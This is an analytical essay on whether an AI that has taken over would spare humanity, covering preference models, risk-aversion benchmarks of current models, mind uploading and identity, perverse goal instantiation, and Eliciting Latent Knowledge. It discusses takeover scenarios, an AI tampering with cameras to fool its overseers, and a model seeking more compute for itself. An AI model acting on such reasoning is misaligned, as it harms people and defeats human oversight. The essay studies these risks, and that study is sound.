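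The "sated" AI wants each extra galaxy less than the last. Suppose it values R galaxies at ln R, so that every doubling of its territory is worth the same, and adds a bonus, w, if people survive. If sparing people means giving up one galaxy out of 20 billion, ln R falls by about one 20-billionth. A w of one billionth is 20 times that loss, so the AI spares people, even though it values a doubling of its territory about 700 million times as much as their survival.

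| AI | Spares people if | With these numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tithing | c ≤ fR | 1 galaxy ≤ 20 galaxies | People live |
| Pricing | c ≤ V | 1 galaxy ≤ 0.00008 galaxies (false) | People die |
| Sated | ln R − ln(R − c) ≤ w | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ ≤ 10⁻⁹ | People live |

If the reachable universe is ten times as large, the same delay loses ten galaxies. The tithing AI still spares people because its budget has also grown tenfold, and the sated AI still does because the proportional loss is unchanged. The pricing AI has even more reason to kill them, since it would spare them only if no more than 1.6 million galaxies were within reach.

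People might still survive under the pricing AI if sheltering them caused no delay, for example because the AI was still testing its probes. A delay of about 14 minutes would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, but keeping people alive would use far less than one star.

### Peaches and apples

The commenter who raised the galaxy objection used fruit as an example. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 spends all their fruit money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. A taste for variety might change this, but a person content with their five favourite fruits would still never buy their tenth favourite. The commenter therefore thought that small motives fail by default and succeed only if the AI has some extra feature, such as diminishing returns, and that Greenblatt had it backwards in giving only a 20% chance that a small motive would be too weak.

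The commenter also described a model that chooses what to turn each galaxy into. Suppose it has a one in a thousand chance of choosing "a preserved Earth". If it decides in one step, it creates about 20 million preserved Earths. If the plan takes four steps and the model can change its mind at each, it must choose preservation all four times. The chance then falls to one in a trillion per galaxy, and it probably preserves none. A model might therefore express a weak preference when asked a quick question but never act on it in a long project.

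Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He called the fruit example a slight preference, whereas by slight concern he meant that the AI would "actually pay small costs at the margin" in the decisions it really faced, for instance because it respected the wishes of existing agents. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up would have no reason to spare the people who happened to be using it first.

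A critic replied that this amounted to expecting a superintelligence to share human scope insensitivity, the tendency to react to a huge quantity much as to a small one. The critic called the idea "absolutely bonkers" because a general version of this trait would badly damage the AI's other abilities. The commenter with the peaches added that giving by share describes some human behaviour well but fits poorly with a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results. Greenblatt said only that some other pattern of preferences was plausible, and that it wasn't obvious to him that advanced minds would value the universe roughly linearly.

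The critic is right that training would probably correct a general insensitivity to quantity, because an AI that treated the loss of a thousand factories like the loss of one would plan badly. But an AI could count factories correctly and still have a rule against killing existing people. Following that rule would lose it one galaxy in 20 billion, which is too little to make it much less capable. The argument from capabilities therefore doesn't rule out the concern Greenblatt describes, though it gives no reason to expect that concern.

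Greenblatt is only partly right that his argument doesn't need diminishing returns. Suppose an AI devotes resources x to its own projects and y to people, and values the result at (1 − f) ln x + f ln y. It will always devote the fraction f to people, but only because the logarithms make its returns diminish. If its returns were linear, it would put everything into whichever use it valued more. An AI with linear returns could still spare people if it followed a rule requiring it to, or if one of its competing factions cared about people, controlled a billionth of the resources, and could keep that share when the others wanted it.

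Another commenter doubted that even humans respect existing agents' wishes in the way Greenblatt's argument requires. The commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality requires them to build a superintelligent paperclip maker and let it turn them all into paperclips, including their children. These beings would strongly object to being stopped, but the commenter predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. This is a good example of people overriding another species' wishes, but they would be doing so to save lives, so it doesn't show that they would kill the aliens to gain a galaxy.

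### Other weak wishes

An AI might try to give people a share and still fail to save them because it cared about too many other things. A commenter on the *Notes* suggested that the AI might have a nearly endless list of other concerns, each at least as strong as its concern for people. In an online answer accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want.

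Whether people survive depends heavily on how many small wishes the tithing AI has. Suppose it divides a thousandth of its wealth, or 20 million galaxies, equally among them. With ten million wishes, each gets two galaxies, and people survive. With a billion, each gets a fiftieth of a galaxy, which isn't enough for a four-month delay. However, the same delay could satisfy several wishes, so an AI that also wanted to keep whales, old buildings or a record of every species could combine the shares for those wishes. Only wishes about things on Earth would help, and nobody knows how many of those an AI would have.

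One commenter pointed out that if an AI cared about whales or chimpanzees as much as humans, it would need a much larger rescue plan. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about humans' wishes. If it did want to save everything, it could leave the Earth habitable. If that delayed the AI by a year, it would lose about three galaxies, well within a budget of 20.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined GPT-100 refusing to spare humanity because GPT-99, GPT-98 and all their predecessors would then want Earths too. Another reader replied that people already exist, so the AI cannot avoid choosing what happens to them. This is a good answer if the AI has a rule about how to treat existing beings, but it wouldn't persuade an AI that compares people with everything else it could make from the galaxy.

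More wealth doesn't help an AI when two of its wishes conflict over the same thing. The commenter with the peaches argued that if small motives matter, odd ones should matter too, such as a wish to make the Earth beautiful or to fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that an AI could destroy the Earth for some such purpose and still keep people alive. His reply covers wishes about the planet, but an AI might also have wishes about what people should be like. In an exchange with Christiano, Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but not if he could spend it changing their lives in a way he valued more. Similarly, an AI with spare galaxies could still prefer improving people to leaving them as they are.

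The answer accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* warns that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. Low-weight values might guide the AI's actions once it had satisfied its stronger ones, but a value it lacked never would. An AI that had satisfied its stronger values would therefore spare people only if its small concern for them was already the right kind.

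Whether the AI spares people also depends on whether all its other wants level off. Suppose one doesn't, and each galaxy spent on it adds k in value. The AI spends galaxies on its other wants until another one would add less than k, which happens after 1/k galaxies, and spends all the rest on the unlimited want. It would then lose kc in value by giving up c galaxies to spare people, so it spares them only if w ≥ kc. If it switches to the unlimited want after a billion galaxies, k is a billionth, and an AI with w at a billionth only just spares people. If it switches after a thousand galaxies, k is a thousandth, and the same AI doesn't spare them.

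### Whether the question is worth asking

One participant in a related online discussion argued that even working out how much sunlight to leave for humanity would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth to the AI. The AI would have to keep modelling people as their society grew, and many of its other calculations would become harder. The participant compared this to adding a second arm to a pendulum, which makes a simple problem very difficult.

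An AI with a star's worth of power would probably use less energy thinking about people than the Earth receives in sunlight. By Landauer's principle, that sunlight could power about 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures a second at room temperature. All of today's computers perform roughly 10²² operations a second, by the estimate used earlier to compare a person's matter with computers. Even if the AI's computers used a million times the theoretical minimum energy, thinking about people would use more than that sunlight only if it took over five billion times the world's present computing power. The AI could also limit the modelling by keeping people in closed habitats.

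The objection is stronger early on, when computing power is scarce. But an AI taking over the world must think hard about people anyway, because they might resist. Deciding to spare them would add little to that work.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the AI could still fail to consider whether to save people. Their survival would then depend on how its machines normally operated. People might survive if the machines built around inhabited places, even if the AI never weighed their lives against a galaxy. But machines that cleared whatever was in the way could kill people the AI would have chosen to save if it had thought about it.

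### Telling these AIs apart

People are safest with an AI that has a firm rule against killing anyone who already exists. They are also fairly safe if the AI cares about them at all and its other goals gain little from more resources long before it runs out of galaxies. A fixed share of the AI's resources protects them if it is large enough and not divided among too many other goals. The most dangerous AI has a goal with no limit and judges every choice by the final arrangement of matter.

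One way to tell these AIs apart would be to offer a model the same trade at different levels of wealth. As it got richer, a tithing AI would give up more to protect people, while a pricing AI's limit would stay the same. The sated AI would also give up more, but offering gambles could distinguish it from a tithing AI whose own projects had linear returns. That tithing AI would accept any gamble with a higher average payoff than the certain alternative, while the sated AI, which has diminishing returns, would prefer a somewhat smaller certain payoff.

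In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested current models on gambles like these. They offered each model a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average. They repeated this with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million and measured what share of the average each model would give up for certainty. The first three rows below come from simple formulas. The "bounded" row uses −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars, so money beyond about $1,000 adds almost nothing.

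| Type of returns or model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic, with no other wealth | 13% | 13% |
| Bounded | 1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Less than 4% | Less than 4% |

The four frontier models all became more cautious as the sums grew, which is encouraging because even logarithmic returns would be enough for the sated AI to spare people. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that this method cannot distinguish a dislike of risk from having little use for more money. The models may also have copied human caution about large sums, and their caution over $10 million may not extend to resources on the scale of a galaxy.

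Other results from the same tests are less reassuring. When the payoffs were tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol maximised the expected number, and it kept doing so when told that more tokens meant more computing power for itself. Newer models were generally more likely to reason this way, as the pricing AI does about galaxies. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and became more cautious when its own computing power was at stake.

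Some models also behaved as if they followed rules. When a bad result meant that a bridge would close or the authorities would seize a bank, they treated the limit as one they must not cross, and rewording the question barely changed their choices. This resembles the restraint Greenblatt has in mind, but the researchers had spelled out the consequences. An AI that had taken over would have to apply such a rule to people unprompted.

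Developers might also train AIs to have diminishing returns. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) recommend this so that people could pay misaligned AIs not to rebel. Forethought, the research group that published the report, acknowledges that the payments would not deter an AI almost certain to win. But if such an AI took over, its diminishing returns would still make it value one more galaxy less.

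Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach four models the bounded returns in the table. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to answer as a copy of itself would after reading the description. The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as their copies did, while the two Qwen models learned less. In the Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly from money to computing time and more weakly to lives saved. That difference could help people, because to spare them, an AI needs to lose interest in extra resources without losing interest in lives.

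The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. If an AI that had taken over were impatient in the same way, that could undo the benefit, because the AI might want the extra galaxy less but object more to the four-month delay.

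## What has to be kept for a person to survive

Even an AI willing to give up the resources of a galaxy to preserve people would have to decide what counts as preserving them. If it scanned them, it would need a test for whether each mind it stored or ran was still the same person. No test is accepted by everyone, because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and neuroscientists don't know exactly which features of the brain hold memories and character.

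### What makes someone the same person

On the biological view, people survive as long as their brain or living body does. On the psychological view, they survive if someone in the future has memories and other mental states that developed from theirs in the right way. On the further-fact view, being the same person depends on something beyond continuity of body or mind, such as having the same soul. An AI could check whether a brain was alive and compare an upload's memories with the original's, but it could not detect a further fact. If the further-fact view is right, the AI could copy every physical detail of a person and still not know whether the person had survived.

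A perfect copy of a person doesn't settle whether that person survives. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would think and feel just as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

An upload might also have no experiences. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think anything organised in the right way can be. Chalmers defends functionalism by imagining that engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying they are conscious. If they were losing consciousness, it would either vanish when a single chip went in or fade without their noticing. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that the person stays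 conscious throughout. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living cells can reply that the chips would produce the same reports even if the person had stopped having experiences.

### Three ways to upload someone

Chalmers compares three kinds of uploading. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to scan it. Non-destructive uploading, which nobody knows how to do, leaves the original person unharmed. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons, model their behavior and replace them one by one.

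Besides the biological and psychological views, he considers a "closest-continuer" view, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. If uploads are conscious, the views give roughly these verdicts:

| Kind of uploading | Biological view | Psychological view | Closest-continuer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | The person dies | The person survives | The person survives as the upload |
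| Non-destructive | The person survives in their body | The body and the upload both have a good claim | The person survives in their body |
| Gradual | The person dies, though no single step seems fatal | The person survives | The person survives |

The further-fact view gives no verdict on any of them until someone says where the further fact goes.

One argument against uploading starts from the non-destructive case, in which a machine scans Dave without hurting him and runs the upload. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists accept that it could. On their view, Dave's survival depends on what happens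 to somebody else, which many people find unacceptable.

Derek Parfit offered a different answer, which Chalmers adapts to uploads. Parfit considered a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into separate bodies and both keep working. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit thought the original's relation to each of them still contains everything worth wanting in survival, so identity is not what matters. In the same way, Dave might survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either.

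Even if Parfit is right, an AI wouldn't be entitled to make a backup of Dave and kill him a year later. By then Dave would have a year of experiences that the backup lacked, and he would presumably object.

Gradual replacement supports the opposite conclusion, that a person could survive uploading. Suppose engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If he is still Dave after every replacement, he is still Dave at the end. Anyone who denies this has to say either that replacing some small part, perhaps a single neuron, kills him, or that he survives to a lesser and lesser degree. Either answer raises the worry that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains is killing us too. The engineers could then shorten the process from years to hours to seconds, until it was almost the same as destroying the brain and immediately starting an upload.

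A critic can answer that the stages in between matter. If shipbuilders replace a ship's planks one at a time, most people consider it the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He is more confident about gradual uploading, which he considers the safest kind. An AI that took his advice would have to upload people while they were alive, rather than kill everyone first and scan them afterwards, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*.

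An AI that froze people's brains would keep more possibilities open than one that kept only the data. Chalmers thinks reviving a preserved brain would be like waking someone from a long coma, so the original person would survive. Running an upload made from the same brain would raise the same doubts as destructive uploading.

He also considers rebuilding people from records such as videos, letters, medical scans and the memories of their friends. A superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these because human brains have much in common. But the less the records contained, the more it would have to make up, and once the person was gone nobody could check the result.

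### What philosophers believe about uploading

Chalmers cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which asked 931 professional philosophers whether a person survives a teleporter that destroys them and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Supporters of the psychological view mostly chose survival (67%, with 22% choosing death), while supporters of the biological view mostly chose death (70%, with 12% choosing survival).

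The survey's organisers repeated it in 2020 with a larger group and added a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Of the about 1,000 philosophers who answered, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this is death, 27% chose survival and 18% gave some other answer. Opinion on the teleporter was closer, at 40% for death and 35% for survival. Unlike a teleporter, an upload doesn't produce a living brain, so doubts about whether a computer can be conscious probably explain some of the difference.

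The psychological view was still the most popular theory of identity in a 2020 survey of philosophers, with 44% support, against 19% for the biological view and 15% for the further-fact view. An AI that adopted the psychological view would probably conclude that people survive uploading, but the philosophers' most common answer about uploading was that they die. The results therefore give an AI no consensus to follow. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and a vote can't show which theory is true.

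### Which parts of the brain hold a person's memories

If the psychological view is right, the AI needs to keep only a person's memories and character, and these don't seem to depend on continuous brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors have also kept their memories after long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memory is more fragile, so a scan might lose whatever the person was thinking about just before it.

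Animal experiments also suggest that long-term memories depend on lasting physical changes. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite evidence that blocking protein production around the time of learning disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later has no effect on recall. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes another experiment, in which nematode worms remembered what they had learned after researchers froze and revived them. No independent group has repeated this, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

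Most neuroscientists believe these lasting changes are mainly in the connections between neurons, called synapses. A map of the connections is not enough, however. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a wiring map records how many synapses join each pair of neurons, but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or how readily each neuron fires. A scan could add these details in stages. The losses in the last column are guesses, because nobody has built an upload of a person from any kind of scan:

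| What the scan records | What it still misses | What the person might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The strength and speed of each connection | Much of what they had learned |
| Also the size and shape of each synapse | Molecules that make similar-looking synapses behave differently | Some memories and skills, and parts of their temperament |
| Also the types and positions of molecules | The brain's activity and chemical state at that moment | Recent thoughts and perhaps their current mood |

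Electron microscopes already record the size and shape of synapses, which in some types of cell predict much of their strength. But Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, point out that a working synapse and a silent one could look the same in these images. To tell them apart, researchers might need a scan that shows which receptors the synapse has and how they line up with the neuron on the other side. They can see such molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue until the details are visible under a light microscope.

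Some chemicals in the brain also change how whole circuits behave, for example when a person becomes alert. A single snapshot doesn't show which state the brain was in, but it can show the receptors that respond to these chemicals, which helps modellers predict how the brain would behave in each state.

Even a very detailed scan would have to be turned into a working model. Kording and colleagues propose training a machine-learning system to predict how each part of a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. Researchers would have to measure living tissue and image the same tissue, and do this for hundreds of types of synapse and cell. No suitable dataset exists yet. Once trained, the system could work from images alone, so an AI would not need recordings from every person it wanted to upload. But the AI would have to do these experiments while it still had living brain tissue.

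Memories might also depend on features that would seem minor in a scan. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list chemical changes inside cells, the insulation around nerve fibres and the mesh of molecules around some neurons. They also describe how dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappear from mature neurons in the cold and return in the same places when the neurons warm up. The spines' locations must therefore be stored in something else, which a scan of a cooled brain might also need to capture.

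It is also unclear how exact the copy must be. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers remove connections or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to run in much noisier conditions. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but the same small error in every neuron does not, and gave the example of LSD, which changes a person's whole state of mind although only about a microgram reaches the brain. The first commenter answered that LSD visibly affects even small groups of neurons in a dish, so engineers would catch an error like that early. They might still miss a subtler error, which could leave an upload walking and talking normally but more anxious than the original, or less fond of its children.

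### What neuroscientists expect a preserved brain to keep

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to work presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly. The respondents disagreed on how detailed a scan would have to be to read a memory.

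Survey respondents then considered a laboratory animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixatives and cold. They estimated the probability that this brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories." The median estimate was 41%, but few respondents gave an answer near it, since answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

Another question was about the chance of building an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if modellers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. An AI could therefore improve its chances by recording people's brains before scanning them, but it would have to invent better instruments first. Zanichelli and colleagues reported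 in 2025 that no method had captured the individual signals of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group replied to the invitation, so the results may not represent the field. The question also assumed perfect preservation. If an AI collected brains hours after death, as could happen in *AI 2027*, the loss of blood flow might already have killed cells and destroyed synapses.

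The survey measured confidence that the information would be there, not that the person would survive. A neuroscientist who held the biological view of identity could have answered 100% and still thought the upload would be someone else.

### How much of an animal anyone has copied

Researchers have made the most progress with the fruit fly. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium finished a map of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the largest brain map to date, which followed in September 2026 and covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the total as about 166,700 neurons. A human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many.

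Mapping nervous systems is getting cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the original map of the worm's nervous system cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Some researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but they used simplified neurons and had no complete map of a person's brain to copy.

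Simple models of the fly brain already work surprisingly well. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain of a female fly, using the same settings for every neuron. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still predicted which neurons would respond to particular sensations and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming.

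In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly." Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as dust on the fly's antennae, activated sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The model ran for 15 milliseconds.
3. Eon's software read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into a command such as "turn left" or "groom."
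4. Existing software that already knew how to move a fly's body carried out the command.

The brain model selected among a few behaviours but didn't coordinate the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate them, and Eon had left those neurons out. A short list of rules, such as grooming whenever there is dust, could have produced much the same video. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to call the fly "not a full blown copy" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

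In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and two colleagues connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a separate neural network to turn the model's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs and the model contained no fly neurons. An AI that judged its uploads by their behaviour alone could similarly mistake an imitation for a person who had survived.

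A newer model avoids some of these problems. Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented it at a neuroscience conference in November (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). His team linked each of the 96 muscles in a virtual fly's legs to the neurons that control it in the nerve cord map, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors in the same way. When the virtual fly turned, the neurons that carry steering signals from the brain behaved much as they do in living flies. When the researchers activated those neurons, the virtual fly changed direction.

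This is much better evidence than a video, but almost every fly can walk and turn. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the fly does, whereas learning shapes much more of the cortex in mammals. A model can therefore reproduce a typical fly without keeping anything that one particular fly has learned. A better test for uploading, which none of these fly projects ran, would be to teach an animal something, scan it and see whether the emulation remembers it.

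The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave even odds of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. These dates are weak evidence about how long a superintelligent AI would need.

### Why a stored mind is not a life

Under Greenblatt's definition, a person who has been perfectly scanned is still dead if nobody ever runs the scan. But running it wouldn't be enough if the upload couldn't change. A brain alters its connections as it learns, and an emulation has to do the same. Without the right rules for changing those connections, an upload might remember its childhood but never form another lasting memory. An AI could also restart an upload from the same stored state every morning. This would preserve the person's mind as it was on the day of the scan, but the person would never finish a book or get over a loss, because each restart would erase the previous day's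 memories.

People also care about each other. If an AI ran a woman's upload but left her children in storage, her mind might be intact, but she would have lost much of what she lived for. The AI could give her simulated children who behaved like the real ones, but she might not want them if she knew what they were. In the 2020 survey, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter an "experience machine", which gives people whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from reality, and 13% said they would. Uploads who shared a virtual world with their real families would be much better off than people in such a machine, because their relationships would be with actual people.

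Consent matters more because the theories disagree. Someone who believes uploading is death has good reason to refuse it, while someone with a terminal illness might gladly accept the risk. A stored scan can't consent, so the AI would have to ask before it scanned anyone. An AI that was unsure which theory was right could leave people alive in their own bodies, which all of these views count as survival, and upload only those who asked for it. Uploads would also need a way to stop, since even a pleasant life could go on longer than they wanted. In the 2020 survey, 45% of philosophers said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

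## Why a goal of preserving minds can be met without preserving people

Even an AI that had settled on one theory of identity would need a goal definite enough to act on, and it could meet that goal in a way its makers never imagined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls an outcome that satisfies a goal as stated but defeats its purpose a "perverse instantiation". John Danaher repeats one of the book's examples in a discussion for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses everyone's face in a grin. When they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

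A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the book, contrasted this with the genies of fiction, who twist wishes on purpose. The AI simply does what satisfies the goal and ignores whatever its makers left unsaid. An AI with only slight concern for people would have some reason to look for such solutions, because any resources it uses for people can't go toward goals it cares about more.

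### Five goals and the cheapest way to meet each

An AI with the goal of keeping every human body alive could sedate everyone, stack them in racks and feed them through tubes, without providing homes, daylight or anything to do. If "body" were defined carelessly, the AI might even count a dish of cells as a living human body. Laboratories still grow such cells from Henrietta Lacks, who died in 1951. In either case, nobody would think or feel anything again. The same goal would also forbid uploading, even for people who wanted it.

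The designers could instead tell the AI to keep the information in every person's brain. The AI could then store brain scans rather than keep bodies alive. On the estimate given earlier, the scans might fit in about 130 grams of diamond. The AI could shrink the data further by recording what human brains have in common only once, and by choosing the loosest standard of accuracy the goal allowed. The scans might preserve people's memories and character, but those people would never experience anything again.

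A third goal, to keep every mind running, can't be met by only storing minds, but it doesn't specify how fast they must run. If each upload used as much power as a living brain, everyone's uploads would use 160 billion watts. If running them a billion times more slowly used a billionth of the power, they would use 160 watts, less than two human bodies do, and each second of experience would take about 32 years.

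If the designers also fixed the speed, the AI could play the same minute over and over. Bostrom imagines an AI that is supposed to make people happy and does so by repeating one minute of drugged ecstasy in uploads forever. Yudkowsky, in a passage Danaher quotes, describes an alien species that shares nearly all human values but gets bored much less easily. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colours. Yudkowsky compares a goal system that is 90% right to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him.

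Under a fourth goal, the AI must keep minds running and approving of how it treats them. The easiest way to get approval is to edit the minds, which in an upload might mean changing some stored numbers. People would then lose the independent judgement that made their approval worth having. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), an early version of this idea, robots built to guard people from harm take away everything risky and operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about it. The contented creatures in *AI 2027* would also meet this goal.

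Under the fifth goal, the AI does what each person would endorse on reflection, starting from the person as they were before it changed anything. For nearly everyone this rules out racks, loops and rewiring, but somebody has to decide what counts as reflection. A person might reach one verdict after an hour's discussion with friends and another after a thousand years alone. If the AI decides, it can pick the procedure that leads to the verdict requiring the fewest resources to carry out.

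Even finding out what people would endorse could do harm. To predict someone's view after years of thought, the AI might simulate those years in such detail that the simulation was conscious. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious simulations "mind crime", and his examples include creating them for study and then deleting them. An AI could create and delete eight billion such simulations to learn what living people would endorse.

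The table applies the literal wording of each goal to five outcomes:

| Outcome | Bodies alive | Brain information kept | Minds running | Running and approving | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedated people in racks | Yes | Yes | No | No | Almost never |
| Stored scans | No | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| One blissful minute, repeated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| People rewired to approve | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
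| People left alone, without power | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the person |

Most people would recognise the outcome in the last row as survival, but it fails the fourth goal. Among eight billion people, some would always disapprove of living under an AI, so the AI could not fully meet that goal without changing them. A requirement added to fix a goal can therefore make it more dangerous.

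Giving an AI a limited goal doesn't necessarily limit what it does. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that only has to make a million paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become slightly more certain by checking again, and it may use enormous resources to do so. An AI with the goal of keeping everyone alive could likewise keep restricting people's freedom to make them safer, because the risk of a death would never reach zero.

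### Goals that depend on sensors

All five goals assume that the AI can tell what is happening to people, and that its goal concerns people rather than evidence about them. But developers can reward an AI only for what they can observe. As the Alignment Forum entry *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains, an AI that plans actions to make the future look good on camera might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans. The AI's model of the world may include the tampering, and the problem is getting the AI to report it.

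The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group founded by Christiano, studied a simpler case in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. ARC's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. If the AI were guarding a person asleep in a shelter instead, an owner who judged by the camera image would reward it equally whether the person was safe or had been taken.

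ARC wants to train a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions about what is really happening. *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two ways a reporter might learn to answer. A "direct translation" converts what the AI knows into terms a person understands. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same images and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers whenever people can see the truth, so rewarding correct answers in those cases doesn't show which one the reporter has learned.

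More cameras would help, but ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* warns that this may fail against sophisticated systems with complex plans. The report also calls it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. One entry in ARC's contest proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when events change but the images don't. A human simulator would fail this test because it would give the same answers whenever the images are the same. But a reporter might pass by changing its answers to unimportant questions while still giving the human simulator's answer about the diamond.

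After a takeover, the AI would have no owner to deceive. These difficulties matter earlier, during training, which determines whether the AI comes to care about people or about signs that people are well. Soares gives the example of an AI that is nice only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. When the AI notices that it treats distant people differently, it might resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to be nice at all.

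### Goals that depend on a model of the world

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people's values concern things they infer rather than things they sense. A person can want strangers to be happy without meeting them or finding out whether they are. Suppose an AI tries to learn this person's values by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the person gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may conclude that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

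Some of the things people value may not exist, which complicates the obvious remedy of having the AI pursue what a person values in the real world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model of the world, but "ghost" may refer to nothing in its own model. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because they form a repeating pattern that even an alien would notice, and knowing about one tree helps in predicting others.

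"Person" probably refers to something real, as "tree" does and "ghost" doesn't, since human bodies and behaviour form patterns that any good model of the world would include. But people developed the concept in a world where every mind had one body and nobody could restart a mind after death. Uploads, copies and stored scans break those assumptions, so the AI has to decide how to extend the concept to them.

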